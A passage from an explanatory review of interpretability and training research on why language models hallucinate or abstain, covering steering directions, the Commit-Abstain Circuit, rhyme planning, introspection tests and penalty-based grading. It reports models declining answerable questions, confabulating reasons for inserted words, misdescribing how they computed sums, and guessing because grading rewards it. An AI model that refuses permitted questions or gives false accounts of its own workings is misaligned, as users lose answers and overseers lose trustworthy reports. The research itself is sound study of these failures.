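The Haiku and Gemma experiments started from features for names. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) instead compared questions a model should answer with questions it should decline. They paired questions that differed only in their subject, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote the invented novel *Starlight Reverie*, and took the difference between the two sets' average hidden states as a direction.

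Adding this direction in the middle layers of the model Qwen3-4B made it abstain more often on questions about invented subjects, and subtracting the direction made it abstain less often. Adding the direction also made the model decline more questions about real subjects. Itai and colleagues recorded only whether the model abstained, so their experiment can't show whether steering made its answers more accurate.

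The researchers calculated two more directions in the same way, one from ambiguous and clear questions and one from harmful and harmless requests. The direction for harmful requests overlapped little with the one for invented subjects, with a cosine similarity of 0.19 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 no overlap). Yet subtracting it also affected the model's answers to questions about invented subjects. When asked who played Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, the model had originally reasoned that it didn't recall such a character. After the subtraction, it called her a main character and invented an actress, Emily Lacey.

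A direction about harm shouldn't contain information about film casts. The most likely explanation is that both directions include a general tendency to decline, and weakening it lets the model answer whether or not it knows the answer. If so, successful steering is weaker evidence than it first appears that the model internally judges what it knows. Ferrando and colleagues' features are more likely to reflect familiarity, because the researchers selected them by which names activated them, not by whether the model refused.

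### The margin between answering and abstaining

These experiments show that researchers can change the decision, but not how often a model makes it badly in ordinary use. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured this in ten assistants with 3 to 14 billion parameters, two from each of five families. Just before a model starts its reply, it gives every token a score. Nguyen and colleagues chose 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "I" (as in "I don't know"), and treated all other tokens as the start of an answer. They then defined a margin for each question x:

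Δ(x) = score of the best answering token − score of the best abstaining token

If the best answering token scores 12 and the best abstaining token scores 9, the margin is 3 and the model leans towards answering. If the margin is negative, it leans towards abstaining. The sign of the margin matched whether the model answered or abstained in its full reply 97.6% of the time.

They used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. KUQ includes questions with no definitive answer, such as unsolved problems. SQuAD 2.0 questions are about a supplied passage that may not contain the answer, and MuSiQue questions require several documents, one of which may be missing.

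The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On MuSiQue alone, the mean was 0.86. The models' outputs therefore reflected whether a needed document was missing, contrary to the context claim.

Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues call this unsupported commitment and describe it as a failure of control rather than of knowledge. But the models also leaned towards declining 29% of the questions they could have answered:

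| Family | Parameters, smaller and larger model | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 4B, 9B | 34%, 11% | 27%, 45% |
| Gemma 3 | 4B, 12B | 41%, 26% | 25%, 16% |
| Llama 3 | 3B, 8B | 32%, 21% | 39%, 45% |
| Ministral 3 | 3B, 14B | 24%, 36% | 29%, 9% |
| Phi-4 | 4B, 14B | 32%, 16% | 21%, 37% |

The models made both kinds of error at similar rates, as expected if their internal warning signal is imprecise. If they were simply overriding the signal, they would mainly make the first kind.

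The 27% also isn't a hallucination rate, since neither of the two unsupported commitments that Nguyen and colleagues describe in detail is clearly a hallucination. In one case, Llama was asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The question was labelled unanswerable, and Llama said they could, which is a reasonable opinion.

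The other question was "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?" It came with a passage about a Scottish election in which many of Labour's key figures lost their seats. Ministral's answer was that Labour's key figures did not return, which is close to the passage's content and corrects the question's false premise.

### Which components produce the margin

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, builds its final hidden state by adding up the outputs of many components. Some are attention heads. Others are MLP sublayers, which process information at a single token position. The margin can therefore be written as a sum:

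Δ(x) = κ(x) + v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_K(x)

Here vₖ(x) is the contribution of component k, and κ(x) collects the terms that don't come from any of these components. A positive contribution favours answering and a negative one favours abstaining.

To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues attached a gate to each candidate, with values from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued training twice from the same point, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close every gate. Gates on irrelevant components opened or closed according to the pressure. The researchers called a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open.

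Nguyen and colleagues call these components the Commit-Abstain Circuit. The circuit contained between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%. Its contributions alone gave the margin the right sign in 88% of cases.

Nguyen and colleagues explain unsupported commitment as a late correction failing to overcome an early commitment. Up to about 80% of the way through the network, the margin in favor of answering grows whether the model eventually answers or abstains. The margin then drops sharply when the model correctly abstains, but when the model wrongly answers, the margin keeps rising until about 90% and falls too late. Components that promote commitment also tend to appear in earlier layers than those that promote abstention.

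The names of the two groups make this account look more secure than it is. The training compares a component's contributions on answerable and unanswerable questions, so the sign of a contribution doesn't determine the component's group. In Nguyen and colleagues' example, a component adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It pushes the model toward answering in both cases, but counts as abstention-promoting because the training closes its gate. Similarly, a component that adds 0.5 on answerable questions and subtracts 2 on unanswerable ones would count as commitment-promoting, although its main effect is to make the model abstain when it should.

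This would explain a puzzling result. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the commitment-promoting components, 31.7% of all questions switched from abstention to an answer, and only 3.4% switched the other way. The margin's AUROC fell by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 when they removed the same number of random components. The commitment-promoting components therefore help a model to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, but they don't simply push it to answer. Removing the abstention-promoting components changed the AUROC by only 0.03, though it also caused more switches to answering than to abstaining.

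Strengthening each group had effects closer to what its name suggests. Multiplying the output of the abstention-promoting components by up to three reduced wrongly answered questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but increased wrongly declined ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. Strengthening the commitment-promoting components had the opposite effect. Both changes resemble moving a cut-off for answering, since they reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

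### A policy that reads the circuit

Nguyen and colleagues had more success when they read the circuit without changing it. They trained a small neural network to predict whether a question was answerable from the components' contributions. The method abstained when the predicted probability was too low. Its decisions were right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. Wrongly declined questions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%.

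A better cut-off can't fully explain this, because AUROC also rose, by 0.08, and it doesn't depend on a cut-off. A network of the same kind that took random components outside the circuit as input reached only about 69%, no better than the margin. The circuit therefore contains information about answerability that is lost when the model adds up the contributions. For example, one large positive contribution can hide many small negative ones.

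The average gain combines very different results: 21.6 points on KUQ, but 8.0 on SQuAD 2.0 and 7.0 on MuSiQue. KUQ's unanswerable questions are about things such as future events and unsolved problems, and may be recognizable from their wording alone. Nguyen and colleagues didn't compare the policy with a classifier given only the question. In Kazei's experiments, much of the apparent signal disappeared under that comparison. The smaller gains on SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue are better evidence of unused information, because whether those datasets' questions are answerable depends on the supplied text as well as the wording.

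The policy also improved on the margin by an average of 6.9 points in two datasets it hadn't trained on, so it didn't merely learn the peculiarities of the three training datasets.

### Whether answering or abstaining is the default

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku declines to answer unless something suppresses the refusal, whereas Kazei found that Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer unless something, apparently a recent date, triggers a refusal. A model that declines by default therefore hallucinates only if some signal wrongly indicates that it knows the answer, while a model that answers by default can hallucinate simply because nothing triggers a refusal.

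Kazei groups Gemma 2 with Haiku, but Ferrando and colleagues' results don't show whether Gemma's unknown-subject feature is on by default and switched off by familiar names, as in Haiku, or off by default and switched on by unfamiliar names. They found that Gemma refuses more when the feature is strong and less when the network can't write along the feature's direction, which could happen in either case.

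Kazei also puts Llama 3.2 3B in this group, because when it didn't correctly answer a question about recent events, it almost always refused. A model could do that by reacting to dates, without any general tendency to refuse.

Support for answering builds up in Nguyen and colleagues' ten models, which looks as if the models answer by default. But the measure may contribute to this pattern, since it compares the highest-scoring of 17 abstaining tokens with the highest-scoring of all other tokens. The measure also tracks the order of events across layers, while Lindsey and colleagues describe which features suppress which others. A network could build up support for a likely answer in its early layers and still decline to answer unless it recognises the name.

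Size may not explain the difference between Haiku and Qwen3-1.7B, although Haiku is presumably much larger. Kazei's three small models also differ widely from one another. Qwen refused only about a third of the recent-event questions it failed, and Gemma's rate fell between Qwen's and Llama's. Kazei's comparison of two Qwen sizes can't show whether size affects the default, because it measured only the correctness signal.

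Model size also had no consistent effect in Nguyen and colleagues' results. In the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, the larger model was more inclined to abstain on both kinds of question. The larger Ministral model was less inclined to abstain on both, and the larger Gemma model made fewer errors of both kinds.

Post-training is the more plausible explanation, and Kazei favours it too. In Haiku, the features behind the default respond to the format of a conversation with an assistant, and the model guesses a sport when that format is missing. Published accounts of training are also consistent with this explanation. Llama 3 was trained to refuse, and Kazei found no equivalent training in the report on Qwen3. According to Gemma 2's technical report, quoted by Ferrando and colleagues, examples encouraging refusal improved factuality.

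This evidence is only a correlation across a few models that differ in many other ways, and developers don't publish everything they do. A direct test would be to post-train the same base model with and without examples of refusal, then trace the circuit in both versions.

### Recognising a name and knowing a fact

The unused-signal explanation predicts that a model has a warning signal that does not affect its output. In the Karpathy example, Haiku's familiarity signal did affect the output, but it reflected recognition of Karpathy's name rather than knowledge of the answer, so it suppressed a refusal that would have been correct.

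Familiarity with a name is a poor measure of what a model knows, because a model can know some facts about a person and not others. Ferrando and colleagues count a subject as known if the model gets at least two facts about it right, even if it is wrong about the rest. The same mismatch may have contributed to the invented titles for Kalai's dissertation. A model that had often seen Kalai's name in computer science papers would recognise it and know the field, so it could write a plausible title without knowing the real one. Nobody has traced the features behind those answers, so this is a conjecture.

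The mismatch would also explain why Cheang and colleagues had less success training Llama to refuse questions where its wrong answers drew on real associations with the subject. A familiar name makes it easier for the model both to recall the right answer and to produce a plausible wrong one.

A model can also make the opposite error, declining to answer because the name is unfamiliar even when a user has supplied a document that says which sport Batkin plays. Nguyen and colleagues' models declined an average of 22% of the SQuAD questions whose answers were in the passage. Unfamiliar names may have caused some of these refusals, though the experiment didn't test for that.

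The policy's gain on questions about supplied text is the best support here for the unused-signal explanation, because on those questions the models computed information about answerability that their own decisions didn't fully use. But Nguyen and colleagues trained the policy to recognise unanswerable questions, and they didn't study wrong answers to answerable ones. Karpathy has written papers, so the question that Haiku got wrong was answerable, and a policy that correctly classified it as answerable would not have prevented the false answer.

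## Whether a model keeps a record of what it meant to say

The circuits that make a model answer or abstain don't determine what the answer will be. According to the intent claim, nothing inside the model determines the answer until the model writes it. Researchers have tested this claim by looking for planned words in hidden states. They have also tested whether a model can use its earlier states to distinguish its own words from words someone else put in its reply.

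### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming verse makes a good test because the last word of a line has to both rhyme and make sense. A model could write the line one word at a time and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could pick the rhyme first and write a line that leads to it. A reader couldn't tell from the finished couplet which method the model used.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph traced "rabbit" back to the line break. Before Haiku wrote any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

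These features also influenced the words in between. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which made the word "like" more probable. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line, "His hunger was a powerful habit". The intervention changed the ending only when applied at the line break.

The researchers then injected features for "rabbit" and "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. Haiku ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. For example, it originally followed a line about moonlight with "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

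The 70% shows how well an inserted plan controls the line, not how often Haiku makes a plan. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may have improvised the others, or the researchers' feature dictionary may have lacked features for the planned words.

### Planning in smaller models

A simpler method also revealed planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, as Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report in *What's the plan?* They steered each model with the vector:

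s = 1.5 × (average hidden state for the target ending − average hidden state for the original ending)

For rhymes, each average came from 85 opening lines ending in the same sound, such as that of "sick" or "pain". Maar and colleagues added s to the hidden state of one token at the end of the opening line. In most models, the next line then had the target rhyme about as often as an unsteered line rhymed correctly.

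They also tested whether the earlier words of the second line led up to the rhyme. They removed the opening line and the last word of the second line, then had the model fill in the last word again. Every model produced a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, even without the opening line to rhyme with.

Maar and colleagues found a similar result with questions. English has "an eye" but "a heart", so a model that plans its noun can choose the article to match. They steered the models at the question mark, away from a noun that begins with a vowel and towards one that begins with a consonant. The models then wrote "an" less often and "a" more often. This happened in all 23 models, including base models, although post-trained models generally planned more.

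The steering vector may have changed more than a plan, because questions about eyes also differ in meaning from questions about hearts. It may have changed how the model interpreted the question, and the model may have chosen the noun only when it reached the article. Even so, the article depended on a noun that the model hadn't yet written. This refutes the strongest form of the intent claim, that nothing inside a model represents anything beyond the next word.

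### Disowning a word

A plan could guide a model's sentence without leaving a record the model can use later. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models can refer back to a plan. Lindsey asked them which word came to mind when they read a sentence such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", prefilled the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

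Lindsey then tried to make it look, from the inside, as if the model had been thinking of bread all along. This required a vector for the concept:

v(bread) = h("Tell me about bread") − average of h("Tell me about …") for 100 other words

Here h is the hidden state just before the model begins its reply. Lindsey added v(bread) to the hidden states at the tokens of the clock sentence, before the point where "bread" appeared in the reply. The text of the conversation stayed the same, but Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own more often.

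The experiment used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word, with another Claude model judging whether each response disowned the word. Three checks narrow down the explanation:

- **A random concept.** Lindsey injected the vector for some other word into the sentence. This didn't have the same effect, so the model wasn't accepting "bread" merely because something had disturbed its hidden states.
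- **Injection after the reply.** Lindsey added the vector for "bread" to the question about whether the word was an accident. This also failed to reduce denials, so it wasn't enough for the concept to be active while the model was giving its verdict.
- **Copying the sentence.** Lindsey measured whether the model could still repeat the sentence exactly, in case the injection had overwritten what it read. In a related experiment with the same kind of prompt, Opus 4.1 could both name an injected concept and copy the sentence, provided the injection wasn't too strong.

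To compare models, Lindsey calculated how far the matching concept reduced the share of words that each model disowned:

reduction = min(D_none, D_random) − D_matching

D is the share disowned when no concept, a random concept or the matching concept was injected. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable of the nine released models in the study, had the largest reductions, and many of the others had smaller ones. Lindsey reported each model's reduction at the layer and injection strength where it was largest, which probably makes the effects look somewhat bigger than they are, especially in the weaker models.

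### Consulting an earlier state or starting again

A model could disown "bread" without any record of a plan by rereading the sentence about the clock, working out what it would have said, and finding that "bread" is an unlikely answer. Alternatively, it could compare "bread" with a prediction it had computed before the reply.

The injection affected Opus's verdict even though the sentence and the reply were the same with and without it, so the verdict must depend partly on hidden states from before the reply. The injection worked best slightly over halfway through the network, where hidden states usually represent more than the words themselves.

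Whether those states contain an intention is less certain. Opus had to say what the sentence brought to mind. With "bread" mixed into its hidden states for the sentence, it may have worked out the answer afresh and concluded that the sentence does bring bread to mind. Lindsey describes a range of possibilities, from rereading the raw text to consulting a finished prediction, and the experiment rules out only rereading the raw text. The vector is some evidence for an intention, because Lindsey recorded it when the model was about to talk about bread.

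In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) studied plans that a model forms without injection. They gave Llama-3.1-70B eight open-ended requests, such as thinking of a food and explaining why it is interesting, and sampled 50 replies to each. For every request, the post-trained model chose among fewer topics than its base version, so it had largely settled on a topic before writing the first word.

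They then started the reply with "Haggis is" and measured the entropy of the model's predictions, which indicates how widely it spreads its probability:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens v. If one token is certain, H is 0, and if two are equally likely, H is about 0.69. The post-trained model had higher entropy when asked for any food than when asked for haggis. The same was true for all eight requests, as we would expect if the inserted opening conflicted with a plan. The base model showed the reverse, so the wording of the requests can't be the whole explanation.

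Asvin G. and Lindsey also asked the post-trained model to report whether someone had written the start of its reply. A network stores vectors for each token and uses them when it processes later tokens. After the model had replied to the open-ended request, the researchers replaced the vectors stored for the user's message with those from the request about haggis. The model then stopped reporting that someone else had written "Haggis is". Across the five topics they tested, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth. The same replacement made the model report a prefill when there was none, in all eight topics, although the timing that worked varied.

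They interpret this as a comparison between the reply and a stored intention. But they replaced everything the model had stored about the user's message, including the request itself, so later tokens were processed as if the user had asked about haggis. A model that worked out afresh what it would have said would therefore change its verdict too. Lindsey's injection is more artificial, but it separates the two explanations better because it left the sentence readable.

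Models also recognise some inserted text without any manipulation of their hidden states. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of prefills that opposed its preferences, and never flagged its own text. The model may recognise such prefills by their style or content, so this ability doesn't require a record of a plan.

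### Reasons for words the model didn't choose

When Opus 4.1 accepted an inserted word, it also invented a reason for having thought of it. In one of Lindsey's examples, Opus confidently gave a plausible reason. In the "bread" example, it began to justify the word and then backed away because the justification was so strange.

None of these could be the real reason, because Lindsey had chosen the word and inserted the concept into the model's hidden states. They were confabulations about the model's own intentions, and their content depended on an internal state.

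Models also give false accounts of how they produced their own answers. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum at about 92, another computed its last digit as 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, separately from learning to add. A model's account of what it meant, or why, is therefore poor evidence about its intentions unless an experiment also changes the model's internal state and checks whether the account changes.

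### How reliably models detect injected concepts

Lindsey measured access to internal states more directly by telling models that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asking whether they detected one. A response counted as a success only if the model reported a thought before mentioning the injected concept, and then named the concept correctly. At the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded in only about 20% of trials. The released Claude models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection.

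In one failed trial, the concept of the ocean was injected into the model. Its response denied any injected thought, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept was affecting the output, but the model didn't report the injection.

The result also depends on how the model is asked. When Lindsey didn't explain the set-up and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the model seemed to recognise the concept in just 2 of 50 responses. Models don't encounter injected vectors in ordinary use, so success at this task may not show how well a model can consult its own plan.

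*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injected thought in 3.6% to 53.9% of usable responses, but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9%. Llama 3.1 405B reported one in 4.3% to 31.7% and named the right concept in 0.7% to 12.9%. Neither model made a false report in 30 to 50 trials without an injection.

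"Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have resembled it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then guess. Correct guesses may come from the injection itself, which makes a model more likely to talk about the concept.

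Some of the apparent detection also comes from a tendency to say yes. Under one of the more effective injections, Qwen agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that layer, it said yes more often when asked whether it had received an injection itself, but at many other layers it was just as likely to say that a different model had received one.

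Other researchers think this tendency explains much more. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) attributes all of the yes-or-no detection in Llama 3.1 8B to a general shift towards answering "yes". *Introspection or entropy?* tested 14 open models and traced such shifts to how confident a model already was in "yes" or "no". *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failed replication on the model that Lederman and Mahowald used, though it tested only two concepts. The evidence for genuine detection in open models is therefore mixed, and weakest for small models.

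These doubts apply less directly to the experiment with inserted words. A general signal that something is wrong couldn't explain why Opus accepted "bread" more often after an injection of "bread" than after an injection of another concept. Lindsey also found that the two abilities depended on different layers. Opus 4.1 detected concepts best when they were injected about two thirds of the way through its layers, but injection there had no effect on whether it disowned a word.

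### Signals that fade before the output

Lindsey's detection test kept the injection going while the model answered, so the model didn't need to remember an earlier state. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during the first exchange of a conversation and stopped the injection before asking about it. They fixed the words of the first exchange in advance, so the model could detect the injection only from what it had stored.

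With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. A readout of the intermediate layers showed a much stronger signal, which peaked near the end of the network and then weakened sharply in the last two or three layers.

This resembles the unused-signal explanation, since the network stored information about its earlier state but mostly failed to express it. But the signal is mixed with other effects of the injections, which also moved answers to questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document made detection worse.

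*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, detects an injected concept. Some features, which the researchers call gates, promote the answer "no" by default. Many weaker features in earlier layers respond to the injected vector and suppress the gates, so the model can say "yes". Similarly, features for familiar names suppress Haiku's default refusal. Resetting the top gates to their normal activity cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Mostly separate mechanisms in later layers identify the concept, which would explain how a model can detect an injection and still wrongly guess "apple".

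The ability seems to come from post-training. The base version of Gemma reported an injected thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. The researchers also tested versions of OLMo from successive stages of training. Training it to imitate good answers wasn't enough, and it began to tell whether a thought had been injected only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

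Post-training can also hide the ability. Removing the direction that controls refusals from Gemma's hidden states raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but it also raised false reports from zero to 7.3%. Models may therefore differ in how readily they report their states as well as in what they can detect. This makes the differences among Claude models hard to interpret, because their post-training also differs.

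### From a planned word to a message

A plan to end a line with "rabbit" is much weaker than communicative intent, which also includes whom the speaker is addressing and what effect the words should have. These experiments don't show that Haiku had any aim about what a reader should believe or feel about a rabbit. A model might represent such aims elsewhere, but experiments on single words and topics can't show whether it does. They also don't answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objection, because changing a hidden state doesn't establish what that state refers to.

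A record of what a model meant to say also doesn't show whether the statement is true. A model that had settled on a wrong birthday before writing it could correctly report that it meant to give that date. As with self-delusion, the record would help only if it marked the date as a guess.

These experiments didn't compare plans before true answers with plans before hallucinations. That comparison is the most important test of whether a lack of intent explains false statements. Researchers could ask a model for birthplaces it knows and birthplaces it doesn't, then measure how early and how strongly its hidden states favour the place it eventually names. If plans were just as early and strong before invented answers, a missing plan couldn't be the cause. If they were weaker, researchers would still have to separate the effect of lacking a plan from the effect of lacking knowledge, for example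 by strengthening the plan for a wrong birthplace. That would probably make the model give the wrong answer more consistently.

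## What changes in training and grading show

Strengthening a model's plan to give a wrong birthplace wouldn't correct the error, but training might teach the model to decline to answer. This habit should carry over to unrelated questions if the model's hidden states already contain a signal of whether it has learned the answer, but not otherwise.

### Training a model to abstain

*R-Tuning* (2023) introduced a simple form of this training. Researchers find the questions in a training set that a model can't answer correctly, then train the model to decline them. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses the same method, training the model to answer these questions with responses such as "I don't know". *R-Tuning* reports that the ability to refuse carried over to other tasks and improved when the model trained on several tasks at once.

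This favours an existing signal, but another explanation is that the model learns to recognise questions that sound obscure, since most models get obscure questions wrong. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar problem: each of their models predicted its own success only slightly better than it predicted another model's. Researchers could test this explanation by training a model to refuse the questions that a different model gets wrong. If those refusals generalised just as well, the training would have taught the model about difficult questions in general. Researchers would also have to count refusals of questions the model can answer, because a model that refuses more questions of every kind would seem to have generalised.

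Other results show only partial transfer. After OpenAI rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that content was missing, the model did far better than o3 on questions about charts whose images were missing, but only nine percentage points better on a broad set of unanswerable questions. The Llama model that Cheang and colleagues trained to refuse refused much less often when its wrong answer drew on real associations with the subject.

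*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that training a model to decline unanswerable questions didn't transfer across even a small change in the prompt. Half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable, and the other half didn't. When the researchers removed this instruction from all the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The instruction doesn't indicate which questions are unanswerable, so a model that could identify them with the instruction presumably still had the information to do so without it. The mixed training may have taught the model to decline only when the prompt told it to.

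Kazei suspects that Llama's correctness signal is unusually strong because Llama 3's post-training taught it to refuse questions it would get wrong. If so, refusal training can strengthen a general signal as well as connect it to the output, so successful transfer wouldn't prove that the base model already had the signal. But the only evidence is a comparison between different companies' models.

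### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Developers can also accidentally teach a model to guess. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, often includes facts that the model didn't learn from its original training text. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information could at first reduce hallucination but later increased it. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises findings that models hallucinated more as the share of new facts in the fine-tuning data rose, and that their responses to questions they couldn't answer imitated the training answers for unknown facts.

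Suppose a developer trains a model to answer "Portland" when asked where Brenda Johnston was born, although the model has never encountered her name. The example teaches the model a fact, but also to respond to an unfamiliar name with a specific place. *R-Tuning* would replace "Portland" with a refusal, which teaches the model to decline when it sees an unfamiliar name. For either lesson to affect mainly unknown questions, the model must be able to distinguish them from known ones. The imitation is therefore evidence against the absolute form of the validity claim, although the model might be relying on how obscure a name looks.

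New facts can cause errors in ways other than teaching a model to guess. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) trained a model on a mixture of known and unknown facts and tested it on questions held out of the training. Accuracy peaked at 93% in the first one or two passes through the data, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts, and stopped falling once the model had learned them. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable.

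The model had answered most of the held-out questions correctly earlier in training, so these errors came from forgetting. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* cites a 2025 finding that newly learned answers also became more probable in irrelevant contexts. The researchers found that their own remedy, adding a small number of known facts late in training, made the model less prone to hallucinate.

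### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Even a model with a good signal of what it knows might learn to ignore that signal if developers reward only correct answers. Under right-or-wrong grading, guessing never scores below abstaining, and it scores higher on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever a test-taker believes about the correct answer.

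Suppose that model A knows a share k of the answers and abstains on the rest. Model B knows the same facts but guesses when it doesn't know, and a share g of its guesses are right. Their scores are:

A: k

B: k + (1 − k)g

If k is 60% and g is 10%, A scores 60% and B scores 64%. Model B also gives false answers to 36% of the questions, but they don't affect its score.

OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but it is also slightly less accurate. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the question and told the models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two, so its lower score had been partly due to its caution.

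Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, but a grader following its instructions may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Adding a separate hallucination test may not help much, because a model that abstains would still lose points on all the other benchmarks.

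### A penalty that depends on the required confidence

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state how confident the model must be before it answers. Call this threshold t, and let a wrong answer cost L points. A correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero, so the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p)L

At the threshold, answering and abstaining should have the same expected score. Setting p = t and the expression to zero gives:

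t − (1 − t)L = 0

L = t/(1 − t)

With this penalty, the expected score for answering is (p − t)/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t.

If t is 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer that is 95% likely to be right then earns 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80 points on average. At 75% the average is zero, and at 60% it is a loss of 0.60 points. A random guess at a stranger's birthday would lose about 2.99 points on average. Ordinary grading, which doesn't penalize wrong answers, corresponds to t = 0.

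Giving one point for a correct answer, zero for a wrong one and t for an abstention creates the same incentives. Kalai and colleagues want the question to state whichever rule is used so that the model can adapt to it. If the rule isn't stated, a model that abstains often will do better when the penalty for wrong answers is high, one that rarely abstains will do better when it is low, and no imperfect model can be best in both cases.

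### Testing the rule on four models

Kalai and colleagues tried the idea on four models from 2025, using SimpleQA. They also tested a simple method for reducing hallucination. The model answers a question twice, independently, and gives the first answer if it judges the two consistent. Otherwise it abstains.

They reported scores with no penalty and with a penalty of one point. The difference between these scores is the share of wrong answers, so the effect of the consistency check, when the question didn't state a rule, was:

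| Model | Right, one answer | Right, with check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check reduced GPT-5's wrong answers by 30 percentage points and its right answers by seven. It used only the model's own output, so the model already had information about which answers were unreliable, even though a single answer didn't show it. The check can't catch errors the model makes consistently. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who chose methods by accuracy would reject it.

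Stating a one-point penalty in the question raised scores even without the check. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, with smaller gains for the other two. Random abstention couldn't have produced these gains. If GPT-5 had declined half the questions at random, its right and wrong answers would both have halved, and its score would have fallen to about 0.025. Unless the instruction also made it better at recalling facts, GPT-5 must have had some information about which questions it was likely to get wrong.

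That information, or the models' use of it, was far from perfect. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, so they would have done better by always abstaining. With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero, where it was used to choose the better of the two answers. A developer would then no longer have to accept a lower headline score to reduce hallucination.

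This experiment supports the claim that grading affects which methods developers adopt. It is weaker evidence that grading caused the models' hallucinations, since the researchers didn't train any models. A direct test would be to train copies of the same model with and without a penalty for wrong answers and compare their errors on unfamiliar types of question.

### Objections to penalising wrong answers

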